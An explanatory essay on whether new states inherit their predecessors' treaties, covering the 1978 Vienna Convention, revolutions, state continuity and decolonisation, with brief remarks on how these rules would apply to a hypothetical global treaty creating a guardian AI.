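# State succession to treaties: whether new states inherit old commitments, and what that implies for an agreement on a guardian AI

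## What is state succession?

State succession occurs when one state replaces another as the state responsible for a territory's foreign relations. South Sudan replaced Sudan in the territory that seceded in 2011, and the Czech Republic and Slovakia replaced Czechoslovakia in 1993. The old states had made treaties that applied to these territories, and governments had to work out which of them, if any, bound the new states.

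### Treaties and who they bind

A treaty is a written agreement between states, governed by international law. It can have any title, such as convention, charter, protocol or pact. This is in substance the definition in the main text on succession to treaties, the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on Succession of States in respect of Treaties* (the 1978 Convention). A bilateral treaty, such as an extradition agreement, has two parties, while a multilateral treaty has more, sometimes nearly every state in the world.

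States have no legislature above them, so a treaty's force comes from the consent of the states that join it. Two states therefore cannot impose duties on a third by an agreement between themselves. A state usually consents by ratification, a formal act that confirms an earlier signature. From then on it must keep the agreement, a principle known as *pacta sunt servanda* ("agreements must be kept"). The preamble of the 1978 Convention lists free consent, good faith and *pacta sunt servanda* as universally recognised principles.

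The party to a treaty is the state itself. In law, a state is a person distinct from its rulers and citizens, much as a company is distinct from its directors and shareholders. A minister signs a treaty as the state's representative, and the state's commitment continues after the minister leaves office. Iraq, for example, ratified the 1978 Convention in December 1979 under Saddam Hussein, and it is still a party even though an invasion overthrew his government in 2003. The Convention places no obligations on individual Iraqis, though some other treaties, especially those on human rights, give rights to individuals.

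This works smoothly as long as the state that made the promise still governs the territory. Succession occurs when that state stops governing it.

### The definition, and what it leaves out

The 1978 Convention defines succession as "the replacement of one State by another in the responsibility for the international ...". The state that is replaced is the predecessor state, and the one that replaces it is the successor state. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body of jurists that drafted the text, preferred "responsibility for the international relations" to the simpler word "sovereignty" because it is neutral about the territory's earlier status, and so fits a colony, a protectorate or a territory under international trusteeship as well as an ordinary province.

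In law, the term "succession" covers only the fact that one state has replaced another. According to the Commission's commentary, reprinted in the records of the conference that adopted the Convention (United Nations, 1979), the term is used "leaving aside any connotation of inheritance of rights or obligations", unlike in everyday speech, where a successor to an estate inherits it. A state can therefore be a successor state in the full legal sense and inherit no treaties.

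In the report on its 1972 session, the International Law Commission (1973) separated the event of succession from its legal effects, for two reasons. Jurists often borrowed from the private law of inheritance, and the Commission warned that states differ too much from individuals for the analogy to be safe. Jurists and governments also used "succession" for any case in which a new state took over old treaties, without asking whether the law required this or the states concerned had simply agreed to it. The Commission did accept one connection between the event and its effects. When a predecessor state consents to a treaty for a territory, it creates a legal link between the treaty and that territory, which a successor state can often use to claim a place in the treaty.

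A succession can come about in several ways. Zimmermann and Devaney (2019), in *State Succession in Treaties*, an encyclopedia entry, give most of the standard examples:

- A colony or other dependent territory becomes independent, as Namibia did in 1990. The 1978 Convention has a special term for the result, a "newly independent State".
- Part of a state separates and the rest carries on. South Sudan left Sudan in 2011, and Sudan continued to exist.
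- A state dissolves, so that only successors remain. Czechoslovakia ended this way, and the Czech Republic and Slovakia took its place.
- Two states unite, as North and South Yemen did in 1990.
- Territory passes from one existing state to another. Britain handed Hong Kong to China in 1997, and no new state appeared.

Independence from a colonial power resembles separation, since in both cases a new state emerges and the old one survives. Dumberry (2015), in *State Succession to Bilateral Treaties*, explains that the two are usually distinguished because a colony was never legally part of the colonial power's own territory and so cannot have seceded from it. Some jurists reject the distinction, but it matters because the Convention binds most new states to the old treaties and exempts former colonies. Zimmermann and Devaney consider the colonial category obsolete now that decolonisation is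 over. If they are right, the next new state will almost certainly come from a separation, a dissolution or a union.

Under Article 6, the Convention covers only successions that conform to international law, which excludes conquest. A change of government is not a succession. The state remains the same legal person, and as a rule keeps its treaties, after a revolution or coup, under military occupation, or even without a working government. The Commission decided in 1963 to give priority to the succession of states, and its draft articles did not cover changes of government.

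A state can also lose much of its territory and remain the same legal person, called a continuing state. Other states accepted Russia as the continuing state of the Soviet Union. The Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, made up of Serbia and Montenegro, claimed to continue the old Yugoslavia's membership of the United Nations, but the claim failed and it had to apply as a new member.

### Two rival answers

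There are two simple views of what happens to treaties after a succession. Under automatic continuity, the predecessor's treaties bind the successor without any act of acceptance. Under the clean slate rule, a new state is free of them unless it chooses to take them on.

Automatic continuity protects the other parties to a treaty. Suppose a country scraps its missiles because its neighbour has promised to do the same, and the neighbour then splits in two. If both new states start with a clean slate, the country has disarmed and neither owes it anything in return, even though it had no say in the split.

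The clean slate rule protects self-determination, the right of a people to decide their own political future. The people of a new state took no part in the old promise. In the case of a colony, the consent came from the power whose rule they have just ended. In the 1960s, some jurists proposed a compromise under which the law would presume that a newly independent state accepted the old treaties unless it objected within a reasonable time. The International Law Commission rejected this. Its members agreed that continuity was generally desirable and knew that many new states had kept their predecessors' treaties, but they replied that this did not make continuity a legal presumption. The compromise would have treated silence as consent, and a new and overstretched foreign ministry is likely to stay silent.

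Dumberry points out that a bilateral treaty also depends on the other party's choice of partner. If the treaty continued automatically, that party would be bound to a state it had never agreed to deal with, so the clean slate protects it as well as the new state. Many new states, however, want to keep the air routes and trade terms that the old treaties secured. Zimmermann and Devaney conclude that neither the clean slate nor automatic continuity works in every case, and the Convention's drafters used both. Dumberry calls the result incoherent, at least for bilateral treaties.

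### The 1978 Convention and its weak standing

The Commission chose succession as a subject for codification in 1949 but did not give it priority. In 1961, as large numbers of colonies were becoming independent, the United Nations General Assembly asked it to give the subject higher priority. The Commission was also drafting the general law of treaties, which became the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (the 1969 Convention), and it deliberately left succession out of that draft to treat it separately (International Law Commission, 1966). The British jurist Humphrey Waldock wrote five reports on succession between 1968 and 1972. Francis Vallat then took over, and the Commission finished its articles in 1974. A conference in Vienna worked through the articles in 1977 and 1978 and adopted the Convention on 22 August 1978.

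The Convention then took eighteen years to get the fifteen parties it needed to enter into force. The fifteenth was Macedonia, now North Macedonia, which joined in October 1996 by giving notice that it succeeded Yugoslavia as a party. That notice of succession brought the Convention into force on 6 November 1996.

Few states have joined the convention since. The United Nations' official status record, *Convention de Vienne sur la succession d'États en matière de traités*, lists 23 parties, compared with 193 members of the United Nations. The most recent to join was Brazil, in 2019. Overheid.nl's *Vienna Convention on succession of States in respect of treaties*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, still showed 23 parties in August 2026. Eleven of them are in the former Soviet Union, Yugoslavia or Czechoslovakia, and none is a permanent member of the Security Council.

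Zimmermann and Devaney attribute this largely to the Convention's text, which favours former colonies. That may well explain why the old colonial powers stayed away, but it does not explain why five former colonies, Angola, Côte d'Ivoire, Madagascar, Niger and Senegal, signed on the first day and have not ratified. Bad timing probably matters too. Dumberry and many earlier critics have noted that the Convention's most elaborate rules dealt with decolonisation just as it was ending.

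Even if every state joined the Convention, it would still have what the French jurist Brigitte Stern, quoted by Dumberry, called the "hidden defect" of any convention on succession. A treaty binds only its parties, and a new state is not a party to any treaty when it is created. It can join the Convention later, but treaties do not normally apply to events before a state joined, such as the state's own creation. So the Convention does not by itself bind the states it was mainly written for.

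The drafters knew this, and Article 7 of the 1978 Convention offers a partial solution. A successor state may declare that it will apply the Convention to its own earlier succession, but the declaration takes effect only with states that accept it. The Czech Republic and Slovakia both made such declarations, and the Czech Republic accepted Slovakia's. For other states, the International Law Commission hoped that the text would guide new states and help settle what the general law was.

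### Customary international law

That general law is customary international law, which consists of rules that arise from what states do because they believe the law requires it. Custom binds all states, including those that have joined no treaty on the subject, as stated in the entry on the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* in the trade-law database LegaCarta. It is the only general law on succession that can bind a state from its first day. So when a new state disputes an old treaty, its lawyers have to ask whether the relevant article of the 1978 Convention matches custom, because an article can be in the Convention without being custom.

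Custom is hard to prove in this field because states have many reasons besides legal obligation to keep a treaty. A new state that goes on honouring an air transport agreement may believe that it must, or it may just want the flights. Its conduct counts towards a customary rule only in the first case. The International Law Commission tried to separate acts of policy in the historical record from acts that expressed a legal right or duty, but it found no general doctrine that explained the record as a whole. Its final text, *Draft articles on Succession of States in respect of Treaties with commentaries* (1974), mixes existing law with proposals for new law, and the Commission conceded that it was not practicable to say which provision was which.

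Later practice has cleared up only part of this. Zimmermann and Devaney find that very few rules of succession are custom beyond doubt. One of the firmest is that when territory is transferred, the old state's treaties cease to apply there and those of the state acquiring it generally begin to apply. Another is that boundaries fixed by treaty survive. In *Vienna Convention on Succession of States in Respect of State Property, Archives*, the British diplomat and lawyer Aust was more pessimistic about the 1983 companion treaty on property, archives and debts, which has never entered into force. Aust suspected that the subject might not suit general rules, and recalled that the former Yugoslav republics divided their assets mostly by "old-fashioned horse-trading".

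A new state that starts with a clean slate is still bound by customary international law. Under Article 5 of the 1978 Convention, a state that is not bound by a treaty must still fulfil any duty in it that also exists under general international law. For example, a new state that did not inherit the Genocide Convention still could not lawfully commit genocide.

### The guardian agreement

The same rules would apply to a guardian agreement, a hypothetical global treaty that would create a guardian AI and set its powers. A guardian AI is a hypothetical AI system, far more capable than any human, to which people have given authority to protect humanity from catastrophe. The states that signed the agreement would presumably mean it to last for generations, and in that time some of them would split, merge or disappear. If each new state began with a clean slate, it would start outside the agreement,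 and a scheme meant to cover the whole world would not cover its territory. Under automatic continuity the agreement would still apply there, but a new political community would live from its first day under an immensely powerful authority that it had never accepted.

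## Does a revolution release a state from its treaties?

Governments fall far more often than states disappear, and a state's treaties generally remain in force when its government falls, even if the constitution changes too. Rulers who took power to destroy the old order have found this hard to accept, and at times the old order's allies have too.

### The French treaties of 1778

In 1778 the United States made an alliance and a commercial treaty with Louis XVI of France. In the alliance it guaranteed France's possession of its islands in the West Indies. By April 1793 the French had abolished the monarchy, executed the king and gone to war with Britain, and a minister from the new republic was on his way to the American capital. President Washington asked his cabinet whether to receive him and, if so, whether to receive him with qualifications.

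Alexander Hamilton, the secretary of the treasury, wanted to suspend the treaties. He noted in *Cabinet Paper to the President* (1793) that they named the king, "his heirs and successors" as the other party, but his main argument was about fairness between allies. He argued that a nation's right to change its government does not entitle it to impose the results on its partners. If a revolution makes an alliance useless or dangerous to the other side, that side can renounce it, because it too has a right to look after its own happiness. Hamilton proposed waiting to decide until it was clear what kind of government France would end up with. Henry Knox, the secretary of war, agreed, and in *One-Third of the Answers to the Questions of April 18th* he and Hamilton told Washington on 2 May that they were answering jointly because their reasons were the same.

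Hamilton never argued that the revolution had freed France. He wanted the release for France's partner.

Thomas Jefferson, the secretary of state, thought that the revolution released neither side from the treaties. His *Opinion on the Treaties with France*, dated 28 April 1793, begins from the idea that a people is the source of all authority in its nation and acts through agents, whom it can replace or reorganise whenever it pleases. Whatever the agents do with that authority is an act of the nation. The treaties were therefore "between the two nations of America and France", both of which still existed, and not with "Louis Capet", as the revolutionaries called the deposed king. Both nations had also changed their form of government since 1778, the Americans by adopting a new constitution, so by Hamilton's reasoning France could have reconsidered the alliance in 1789.

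By Jefferson's account, Hamilton had also argued at a cabinet meeting on 19 April that receiving the minister without qualifications would amount to choosing to keep the treaties. He reasoned that choosing to keep a guarantee during a war was equivalent to making a new one, and would end American neutrality. Jefferson replied that there was no choice to make, because everyone agreed that the treaties were still in force, and "to let it go on requires only that we should do nothing".

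Jefferson accepted that danger could excuse a nation from a treaty, but only if the danger was great, inevitable and imminent. Every contract carries some possibility of danger, he argued, and if that were enough, no contract would be valid. France might become a military despotism, but it had been a despotism when the Americans signed. The guarantee of the islands might draw the United States into the war, but France had not asked for help, and it was doubtful that the Americans could save the islands. If the danger became real, the United States could withhold performance only of the dangerous clause, and might owe compensation for doing so.

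The standard writers on the law of nations mostly supported Jefferson, who set passages from four of them side by side. Grotius, Pufendorf and Wolff all held that a treaty survives a change in the form of government unless its purpose was to preserve that form. A league of two republics to defend their liberty, for example, ends when one of them gives it up. Only Vattel added that an ally could withdraw if the change made the alliance "useless, dangerous, or disagreeable". Jefferson pointed out that Vattel had written elsewhere that mere disadvantage cannot invalidate a treaty. Yet in a private letter in 1789, Jefferson had argued that one generation cannot bind the next.

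Washington received the minister without qualification, and the treaties stayed in force. Congress ended them in July 1798, when it declared the country "freed and exonerated" from them, according to a note printed with the text of the *Treaty of Alliance*. By then Congress's complaint was that France had repeatedly broken the treaties, which is a separate ground for ending a treaty from a change of government.

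Modern law is close to Jefferson's position. Under Article 62 of the 1969 Convention, a state can invoke a fundamental change of circumstances only if the old circumstances were an essential basis of its consent and the change radically transforms what it still has to do under the treaty. A revolution in a partner state rarely meets both conditions.

### The Bolsheviks and the tsar's debts

The Bolsheviks claimed such a release after taking power in November 1917, and renounced the secret treaties of previous governments. In February 1918, the Soviet Central Executive Committee (1918) annulled those governments' state loans and annulled all foreign loans "unconditionally and without any exceptions".

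Most of the quarrel was about loans and confiscated property, but both sides argued from the principle that governs treaties. Denza and Poulsen (2023), in *Settling Russia's Imperial and Baltic Debts*, put Britain's war loans to Russia at £500–600 million and estimate that about 4.5 percent of France's national wealth had gone to the Russian Empire before the war. Within days of the decrees, representatives of nineteen Allied and neutral governments refused to recognise them as far as foreigners were concerned, according to *Russia's Repudiated Loans*, a newspaper report of February 1918. In March, Britain and France declared that no change of authority could affect a nation's debts. They added that the debts would bind any "new State or the new States" that came to represent Russia. This second claim is about succession and is much more open to dispute.

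At the Genoa conference in May 1922, the Soviet delegation argued that a revolution that breaks violently with the past creates new legal standards, and that the government it produces does not have to honour the obligations of the one it overthrew. The American ambassador forwarded the delegation's note to Washington (Child, in *The Ambassador in Italy (Child) to the Secretary of State*). As precedents, the delegation cited the French revolutionary Convention, which had proclaimed in 1792 that "the sovereignty of peoples is not bound by the treaties of tyrants", and the United States, which had repudiated the treaties of England and Spain.

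Neither precedent is a good one. The French republic renounced the treaties of tyrants in 1792, but a year later it relied on the former king's treaties with America because they were useful. The United States was a new state that had left an empire, so its case was one of succession. The Soviet government did not follow its own theory either. It claimed the tsar's gold and bank balances abroad while rejecting his debts, and at Genoa it offered to take on the old obligations in exchange for credits. Denza and Poulsen conclude that the doctrine served mainly as leverage in negotiations.

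The dispute with Britain ended only in 1986. The Soviet Union let the British government compensate private claimants from frozen tsarist assets in British banks. The payments came to about 2 percent of what investors and bondholders were owed. The Soviet Union also dropped its own much larger claim for damage from Britain's intervention in the Russian civil war, which British government lawyers had privately admitted was illegal. The Bolsheviks had not changed the rule, because their creditors rejected the argument and they did not hold to it themselves. But the creditors recovered very little under the rule, and only after nearly seventy years.

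### The Tinoco arbitration

The best-known ruling on the question concerns Costa Rica, where the next government rejected a usurper's promises. In January 1917 Federico Tinoco, the secretary of war, overthrew President Alfredo González. He then won an election by about 61,000 votes to 259 and brought in a new constitution. By August 1919 he had lost his support, and he left for Europe. The restored government returned to the constitution of 1871, and its congress passed a Law of Nullities that cancelled every contract Tinoco's executive had made with private persons.

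Britain took up the claims of two companies. The Royal Bank of Canada held 998,000 colones in banknotes issued under Tinoco, and the Central Costa Rica Petroleum Company owned a concession to look for oil in half the country. Britain and Costa Rica submitted the dispute to William Howard Taft, chief justice of the United States.

Taft (1923), in *Aguilar-Amory and Royal Bank of Canada claims (Great Britain v. Costa Rica)*, held that Tinoco's regime had been a real government whose acts could bind Costa Rica. Costa Rica objected that the regime had broken the constitution of 1871. Taft answered that by that standard no revolution could ever establish a government, since revolutions break constitutions by definition. He relied instead on the regime's control of the country. For two years the courts had sat, the congress had legislated, the people had acquiesced and no rival had claimed power.

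Costa Rica also pointed out that the United States, Britain, France and Italy had refused to recognise the regime, but twenty other governments had recognised it. Taft also reasoned that a refusal is good evidence against a government only when it reflects doubt about who is in control, and the United States had refused because it disapproved of the coup. Britain's earlier refusal did not bar its claims, because Costa Rica had not changed its position in reliance on that refusal.

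Both claims then largely failed on their merits. The bank had paid $200,000 to Tinoco and his brother as the regime was collapsing, and must have known that the money was for their personal use in exile. Taft gave it only a $100,000 mortgage that Costa Rica had obtained over the brother's estate. The oil concession contained tax exemptions that, under Tinoco's own constitution, needed the approval of both chambers of congress sitting together, but only one chamber had approved the concession. Costa Rica therefore lost the argument about continuity but had to give up only the mortgage, because continuity did not cure the defects the contracts already had.

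The dispute concerned contracts, but Taft's reasoning also covers treaties. He quoted the jurist John Bassett Moore's rule that "though the government changes, the nation remains, with rights and obligations unimpaired". He added that a country's courts may have to apply a statute that repeals a treaty, but an international tribunal would still enforce the rights the treaty gave.

### Afghanistan under the Taliban

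Afghanistan ratified the Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women (CEDAW) in 2003. The Taliban seized power in August 2021 and have since shut women and girls out of much of public life, but Afghanistan is still a party to the convention. In September 2024 Australia, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands, supported by 22 other states, announced formal steps against Afghanistan under Article 29. That article requires the parties to negotiate first. If negotiation fails, either side can request arbitration, and if they cannot agree on how to organise the arbitration within six months, the dispute can go to the International Court of Justice.

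Garg (2026), in *Recognition Without Release*, reports that in December 2025 the Dutch government told its parliament that the four states had invited Afghanistan to negotiate and were organising the talks. By October 2026 there was no public report of a meeting or of a request for arbitration. Garg suggests that the four states may fear that talks would amount to recognising the Taliban, and that a recognised Taliban government could take Afghanistan out of the convention. Garg argues that the second fear is mistaken, since the Taliban cannot release Afghanistan from the convention whether or not other states recognise them.

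The older cases support this. Lack of recognition did not stop Tinoco from binding Costa Rica, and it would be strange if recognition allowed a regime to cancel what its state already owed. A recognised government can use any exit a treaty contains, but CEDAW has no withdrawal clause. Under Article 56 of the 1969 Convention, a state cannot leave such a treaty unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it.

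A guardian agreement would have the same protection. A coup or a new constitution in a member state would not release that state from the agreement, and neither would other governments' refusal to recognise the new rulers. The new rulers could still leave under any withdrawal clause in the agreement.

### When is it still the same state?

All these cases rest on the assumption that the old state still existed. Aristotle asked whether a city under a new constitution was the same city, and the question is harder when much of the land and population has gone too. The answer matters because only a continuing state is certain to keep all its treaties.

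In December 1991 the Soviet republics declared that the Soviet Union had ceased to exist. On 24 December the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, wrote to the United Nations that Russia was continuing the Soviet Union's membership, including its permanent seat on the Security Council, with the support of the other states in the new Commonwealth of Independent States. No government objected. Russia took the seat without applying for membership, Soviet embassies became Russian ones, and other states turned first to Russia on Soviet arms treaties.

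Serbia and Montenegro tried the same thing a few months later. Four of Yugoslavia's six republics had left, and the remaining two renamed themselves the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia and claimed to be the old state. The republics that had left objected, as did the United States. In September 1992 the Security Council found that the old Yugoslavia had ceased to exist and that the new one could not automatically continue the old one's UN membership. The General Assembly then told it to apply, and it did not join until November 2000.

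Size does not explain the difference. Russia had about three quarters of the Soviet Union's land and about half its people, while Serbia and Montenegro had roughly two fifths of Yugoslavia's land and a slightly larger share of its people. But Pakistan lost more than half its population when Bangladesh broke away in 1971, and nobody doubted that it was still Pakistan. Whether the old state had dissolved does not explain the difference either, because the Soviet republics had declared that theirs had.

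The attitude of other states explains far more. The other former Soviet republics in the Commonwealth of Independent States backed Russia's claim, while the other former Yugoslav republics opposed the claim of Serbia and Montenegro. Politics surely mattered as well. A vacant permanent seat on the Security Council would have been awkward for the other permanent members, and nobody wanted doubt about who was responsible for the Soviet nuclear arsenal. Serbia and Montenegro had nothing comparable to offer and were under United Nations sanctions over the war in Bosnia.

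The Baltic states of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania were independent until the Soviet Union annexed them in 1940. When they recovered their independence in 1991, they said that they were the same states as before, not successors of the Soviet Union, and so had not inherited its treaties. They had controlled no territory for half a century, but they argued that the annexation was unlawful and that a state survives unlawful annexation. Many Western governments had refused to recognise the annexation and accepted the claim, although Russia maintains that the three countries joined the Soviet Union lawfully.

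Britain's record was less consistent. The Baltic central banks had sent gold to the Bank of England for safekeeping. Denza and Poulsen describe how, in a 1968 settlement with the Soviet Union, the British government used this gold, then worth £6 million, to pay Britons with claims arising from the annexation. Using Baltic gold to pay a Soviet debt risked implying that Britain now recognised the annexation, and government lawyers had to devise contested arguments to avoid that implication. Britain repaid the three states after they regained their independence.

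No single test fits all these cases. A state that claims to continue an old one needs a believable link to it, and an illegal seizure does not necessarily break that link, even after fifty years. Beyond that, the claim succeeds if the states with most at stake accept it. This is not very satisfying as law, because whether a state has kept its promises to others then depends partly on whether they agree that it made them. If a large member of a guardian agreement broke up, its fragments and the other members might have to negotiate over which fragment, if any, was still the original party.

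### States that lose their land to the sea

Jurists usually start from the description of a state in the Montevideo Convention of 1933, which lists a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to deal with other states. Rising seas could submerge some island states' territory and drive away their population. Without drastic action, sea levels could rise by a metre or more by the end of the century, according to The Straits Times' *UN approves resolution on dealing with rising sea levels* (2026). No other state would take over the submerged territory, so there would be no successor. If the island state itself ceased to exist, nobody would be left to perform its treaty obligations or claim its treaty rights.

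In one sentence of its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice held that once a state exists, the disappearance of one of its elements "would not necessarily entail the loss of its statehood". Several participants had asked for a strong presumption that such states continue, but the court did not go that far. Green (2026), in *The Power of 'Constructive Misreading'*, points out that the General Assembly did. Its May 2026 resolution affirmed "the continuity of statehood in the face of sea level rise", without the court's qualification. The vote was 141 to 8, with 28 abstentions.

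The UN Declaration on Sea Level Rise has wider support and more cautious wording. A high-level meeting approved it by consensus on 24 September 2026, and the General Assembly endorsed it without a vote on 12 October. *The Landmark UN Declaration on Sea Level Rise* (Aitken, 2026) describes it as an international consensus on questions including the continuing statehood and UN membership of inundated states. Paragraph 21 follows the court's view that the loss of one element of statehood does not necessarily end a state. A declaration does not bind states as a treaty would, but the absence of any opposing vote is useful evidence of what they accept as law.

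However, *The UN Declaration on Sea Level Rise* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) observes that the drafters gave no reason why statehood should continue. The Baltic states had a reason, the illegality of their annexation, which also let other governments see which states the argument covered. Without a reason, it is hard to know how long an island state would last once its people had scattered and taken other citizenships, or what would happen if its government also stopped working.

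## What do former colonies inherit?

When a colony becomes independent, the colonial power keeps its own treaties. The 1978 Convention has a special rule for the new state, called the clean slate rule. Under Article 16, the new state does not have to keep a treaty in force, or join it, merely because the treaty applied to its territory at independence.

The rule covers all types of dependent territory. Older law treated protectorates somewhat differently from colonies, because a protected state could have its own treaties, and treaties the protecting power made in its name could remain in force. Tonga, which Britain protected until 1970, accepted on this basis that the treaties Britain had validly made for it continued in principle. The International Law Commission compared colonies, protectorates, mandates and trust territories and decided that their differences no longer justified separate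 rules.

But the Convention never defines a dependent territory, even though only former dependent territories get the clean slate. At the *1489th meeting* (1974) of the Sixth Committee, the UN General Assembly's legal committee, Sweden's delegate asked what legal test separates a dependent territory from an ordinary part of a state.

### The precedents

In 1974 the International Law Commission called the clean slate the traditional view, held by most writers and supported by what states had done. Its examples of former colonies were the United States and the Spanish American republics. It also listed states that had broken away from a larger state or emerged from its collapse, including Belgium, Poland and Finland.

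The Commission found a British statement about Finland, which had left Russia in 1917, particularly clear. The British government had received advice that there was "no succession by the new State to the treaties of the old one", and concluded that Britain and Finland had no treaties with each other. It made one exception for duties tied to a place, such as those on river navigation, which would normally pass to the new state.

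Other countries could also use the clean slate rule against a new state. Afghanistan relied on it in a dispute with Pakistan over their frontier, which was based on a 1921 treaty between Afghanistan and Britain. Argentina started from the same rule when considering whether its 1889 extradition treaty with Britain applied to Pakistan, but later agreed to treat the treaty as in force.

The most forceful critic of these precedents was O'Connell, an Oxford jurist who had advised ten newly independent governments. In *Reflections on the State Succession Convention* (1979), he argued that the American cases showed very little, because few treaties existed at the time that a new state could have inherited. Most were political alliances, which would not have survived a war of independence under any rule. The few commercial treaties gave rights to a monarch's "subjects", which the colonists no longer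 were. When Belgium's independence was settled in 1839, there were no multilateral conventions.

O'Connell also had counterexamples. In the 1862 case of a ship called the *Mechanic*, an arbitral tribunal applied to Ecuador an eighteenth-century commercial treaty between Spain and the United States. Ecuador had belonged to Gran Colombia, which had itself broken away from Spain, so the treaty had survived two successions. Norway's official treaty list still showed old Swedish-Russian treaties, on matters such as Sami grazing rights, as applying between Norway and Finland.

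The grazing rights are weak evidence against the Commission's case, because they are tied to land and so resemble the exception that Britain had made for Finland. The *Mechanic* is a better counterexample because it involved an ordinary commercial treaty, but it is a single case. O'Connell's strongest point was that the number of multilateral treaties had grown enormously. He counted 45 general multilateral conventions in 1919 and about a thousand by the late 1970s, of which he thought some 300 were essential to the working of international society. A state that started without treaties in 1975 might therefore have to rebuild most of its legal relations with the world, whereas the gap would have been small in 1919.

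### A right to join without a duty to join

The Commission addressed this problem by separating two questions that writers had often treated as one: whether a new state must accept its predecessor's treaties, and whether it may. A new state could have a right to keep a treaty even if it has no duty to, much as a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification has a right to become a party but no duty to.

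For this reason the International Law Commission called the clean slate metaphor "too broad and too categoric". It is too broad because it implies that independence wipes out the old treaties, when new states often continued or renewed them. It is too categoric because it does not distinguish being free of a treaty from losing any right to join it. Governments were divided on this too. Belgium, in comments printed in the UN Secretary-General's *Succession of States in respect of treaties* (1975), took the clean slate to mean a right to choose, and argued that it could not automatically deprive a new state of rights under its predecessor's treaties.

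For most multilateral treaties, the Convention gives the new state this choice. Under Article 17, the state can become a party by making a notification of succession if the treaty was in force for its territory at independence. It can do so without the other parties' consent, even if the treaty has no clause for admitting new members. The right comes from the link the colonial power created by applying the treaty to the territory.

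The Commission based this on the practice of depositaries, the governments or officials who keep a treaty's official records. The UN Secretary-General, the depositary of many treaties, wrote to each new state to ask whether it considered itself a party. He did not consult the existing parties first, and the Commission knew of none that had disputed a new state's right to join.

Article 22 requires the notification to be in writing. The head of state, head of government or foreign minister normally signs it, and anyone else who signs may have to show proof of authority. Another party counts as having received the notification only when the depositary has informed that party of it.

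Under Article 23, a colony that became independent in January 1980 and gave notice for a treaty in January 1985 would count as a party from 1980. But the treaty's operation would be suspended for those five years unless the states concerned had agreed to apply it in the meantime. The Commission's 1972 draft had backdated the treaty without suspension. Endre Ustor, the Commission's chairman, explained at the UN Sixth Committee's *1484th meeting* (1974) that this had to change because the other parties could not have known during those years whether they owed the new state anything, and a late notice could have put them in breach retroactively.

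The right to join has limits:

- A new state cannot use it if its participation would be incompatible with the treaty's purpose or would radically change how the treaty works. Malawi asked in 1968 about the European Convention on Human Rights, which Britain had ratified. The Council of Europe pointed out that the convention was tied to membership of the Council, and Malawi declared any link at an end.
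- Some treaties are meant for a small group of states. A new state can join one of these only if all the parties agree.
- A treaty that creates an international organisation is subject to the organisation's own rules on membership, which is why Pakistan had to apply to join the United Nations in 1947.

The new state can also attach its own reservations, which are statements that exclude or change some of a treaty's provisions for the state that makes them. Austria objected to this in the comments that the UN Secretary-General circulated. It argued that an heir receives a treaty exactly as it applied to its predecessor, and that the predecessor could no longer have added reservations. Austria thought a new state that wanted reservations should join in the ordinary way. This would be a good objection if the new state inherited the colonial power's place in the treaty, but the Commission thought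 that a notification of succession made the new state a separate party by its own consent.

### Why bilateral treaties need two consents

Under Article 24, a bilateral treaty continues only if the new state and the other party both agree. They can agree expressly or by conduct, for example by continuing to run flights under an old air services agreement. Under Article 25, their agreement does not by itself put the treaty into force between the new state and its former ruler.

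Both new and older states used this freedom to decline treaties. Nigeria, for example, refused to take over certain British extradition treaties. O'Connell reported more cases in which Western European governments declined to continue treaties with successor states than cases in which newly independent states declined such requests. New states therefore sometimes wanted continuity when older states did not.

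### Agreements to hand over treaties

Britain routinely asked its colonies to sign a devolution agreement at independence. In such an agreement, the colonial power passes on to the new state its rights and duties under the treaties that applied there. In its 1957 agreement with Britain, Malaya took over all of Britain's obligations under international instruments that applied to Malaya, along with the corresponding rights. Italy made a similar agreement with Somalia, and the Netherlands made one with Indonesia.

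According to the International Law Commission, Britain wanted these agreements mainly so that other states would not hold it responsible for treaty duties that might remain attached to a territory after independence.

A devolution agreement has only two parties, the colonial power and the new state. Suppose Britain had an extradition treaty covering Malaya with a third country. The third country had promised to hand over fugitives to Britain, and Britain could not change that into a promise to Malaya without the third country's consent. The third country also could not use the devolution agreement to hold Malaya to the treaty, because Britain and Malaya had made the agreement to settle matters between themselves, not to give other states rights. Some national laws let people transfer contract rights without the other party's consent, but the Commission found no equivalent in international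 law.

Article 8 of the Convention therefore provides that a devolution agreement does not by itself give the new state rights or duties towards the other parties to a treaty. The agreement is evidence that the new state is willing to continue the old treaties, which can make it easier to reach separate agreements with those parties.

Britain followed this reasoning when it was the third country. After signing a devolution agreement with France, Laos told Britain that it considered a 1922 Anglo-French convention on civil procedure still in force between Laos and Britain. Britain was willing to continue the convention, but only on the understanding that it remained in force because Britain and Laos had agreed to it, not because of the devolution agreement. Yet Britain appears to have advised Nigeria that Nigeria's devolution agreement was enough to make it a party to the 1929 Warsaw Convention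 on air transport.

Some members of the Commission thought these agreements might be invalid because the colonial power had made them a condition of independence. Others replied that the later agreements mostly kept new states from suddenly losing all their treaty relations. The Commission left this question to the general law on the validity of treaties.

### Nyerere's declaration

In March 1961 Britain proposed a devolution agreement to Tanganyika, now the mainland of Tanzania. Tanganyika was advised that the agreement might let other states hold it to treaties from which independence would otherwise have released it, but would not by itself entitle Tanganyika to demand anything from them. The Commission's later analysis suggests that the advice exaggerated the risk of being held to old treaties, but the advice was right that the agreement could not give Tanganyika rights against other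 states.

Tanganyika refused to sign. Instead, its prime minister, Julius Nyerere, wrote to the UN Secretary-General in December 1961, and the letter was sent to all UN members at Tanganyika's request. Nyerere offered a two-year review period for bilateral treaties. Until 8 December 1963, Tanganyika would keep applying them to any state that did the same, and it hoped to negotiate which ones to keep or change. After that, it would regard the rest as terminated, except any that customary international law kept in force. This exception left room for argument about territorial commitments, such as those on the Nile waters and the port leases at Dar es Salaam.

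Nyerere set no deadline for multilateral treaties. Tanganyika would review them one by one and tell each depositary what it had decided. In the meantime, the other parties could rely on these treaties against Tanganyika if they let it do the same against them. Britain responded with a notice disclaiming any further rights or duties under its treaties with respect to Tanganyika.

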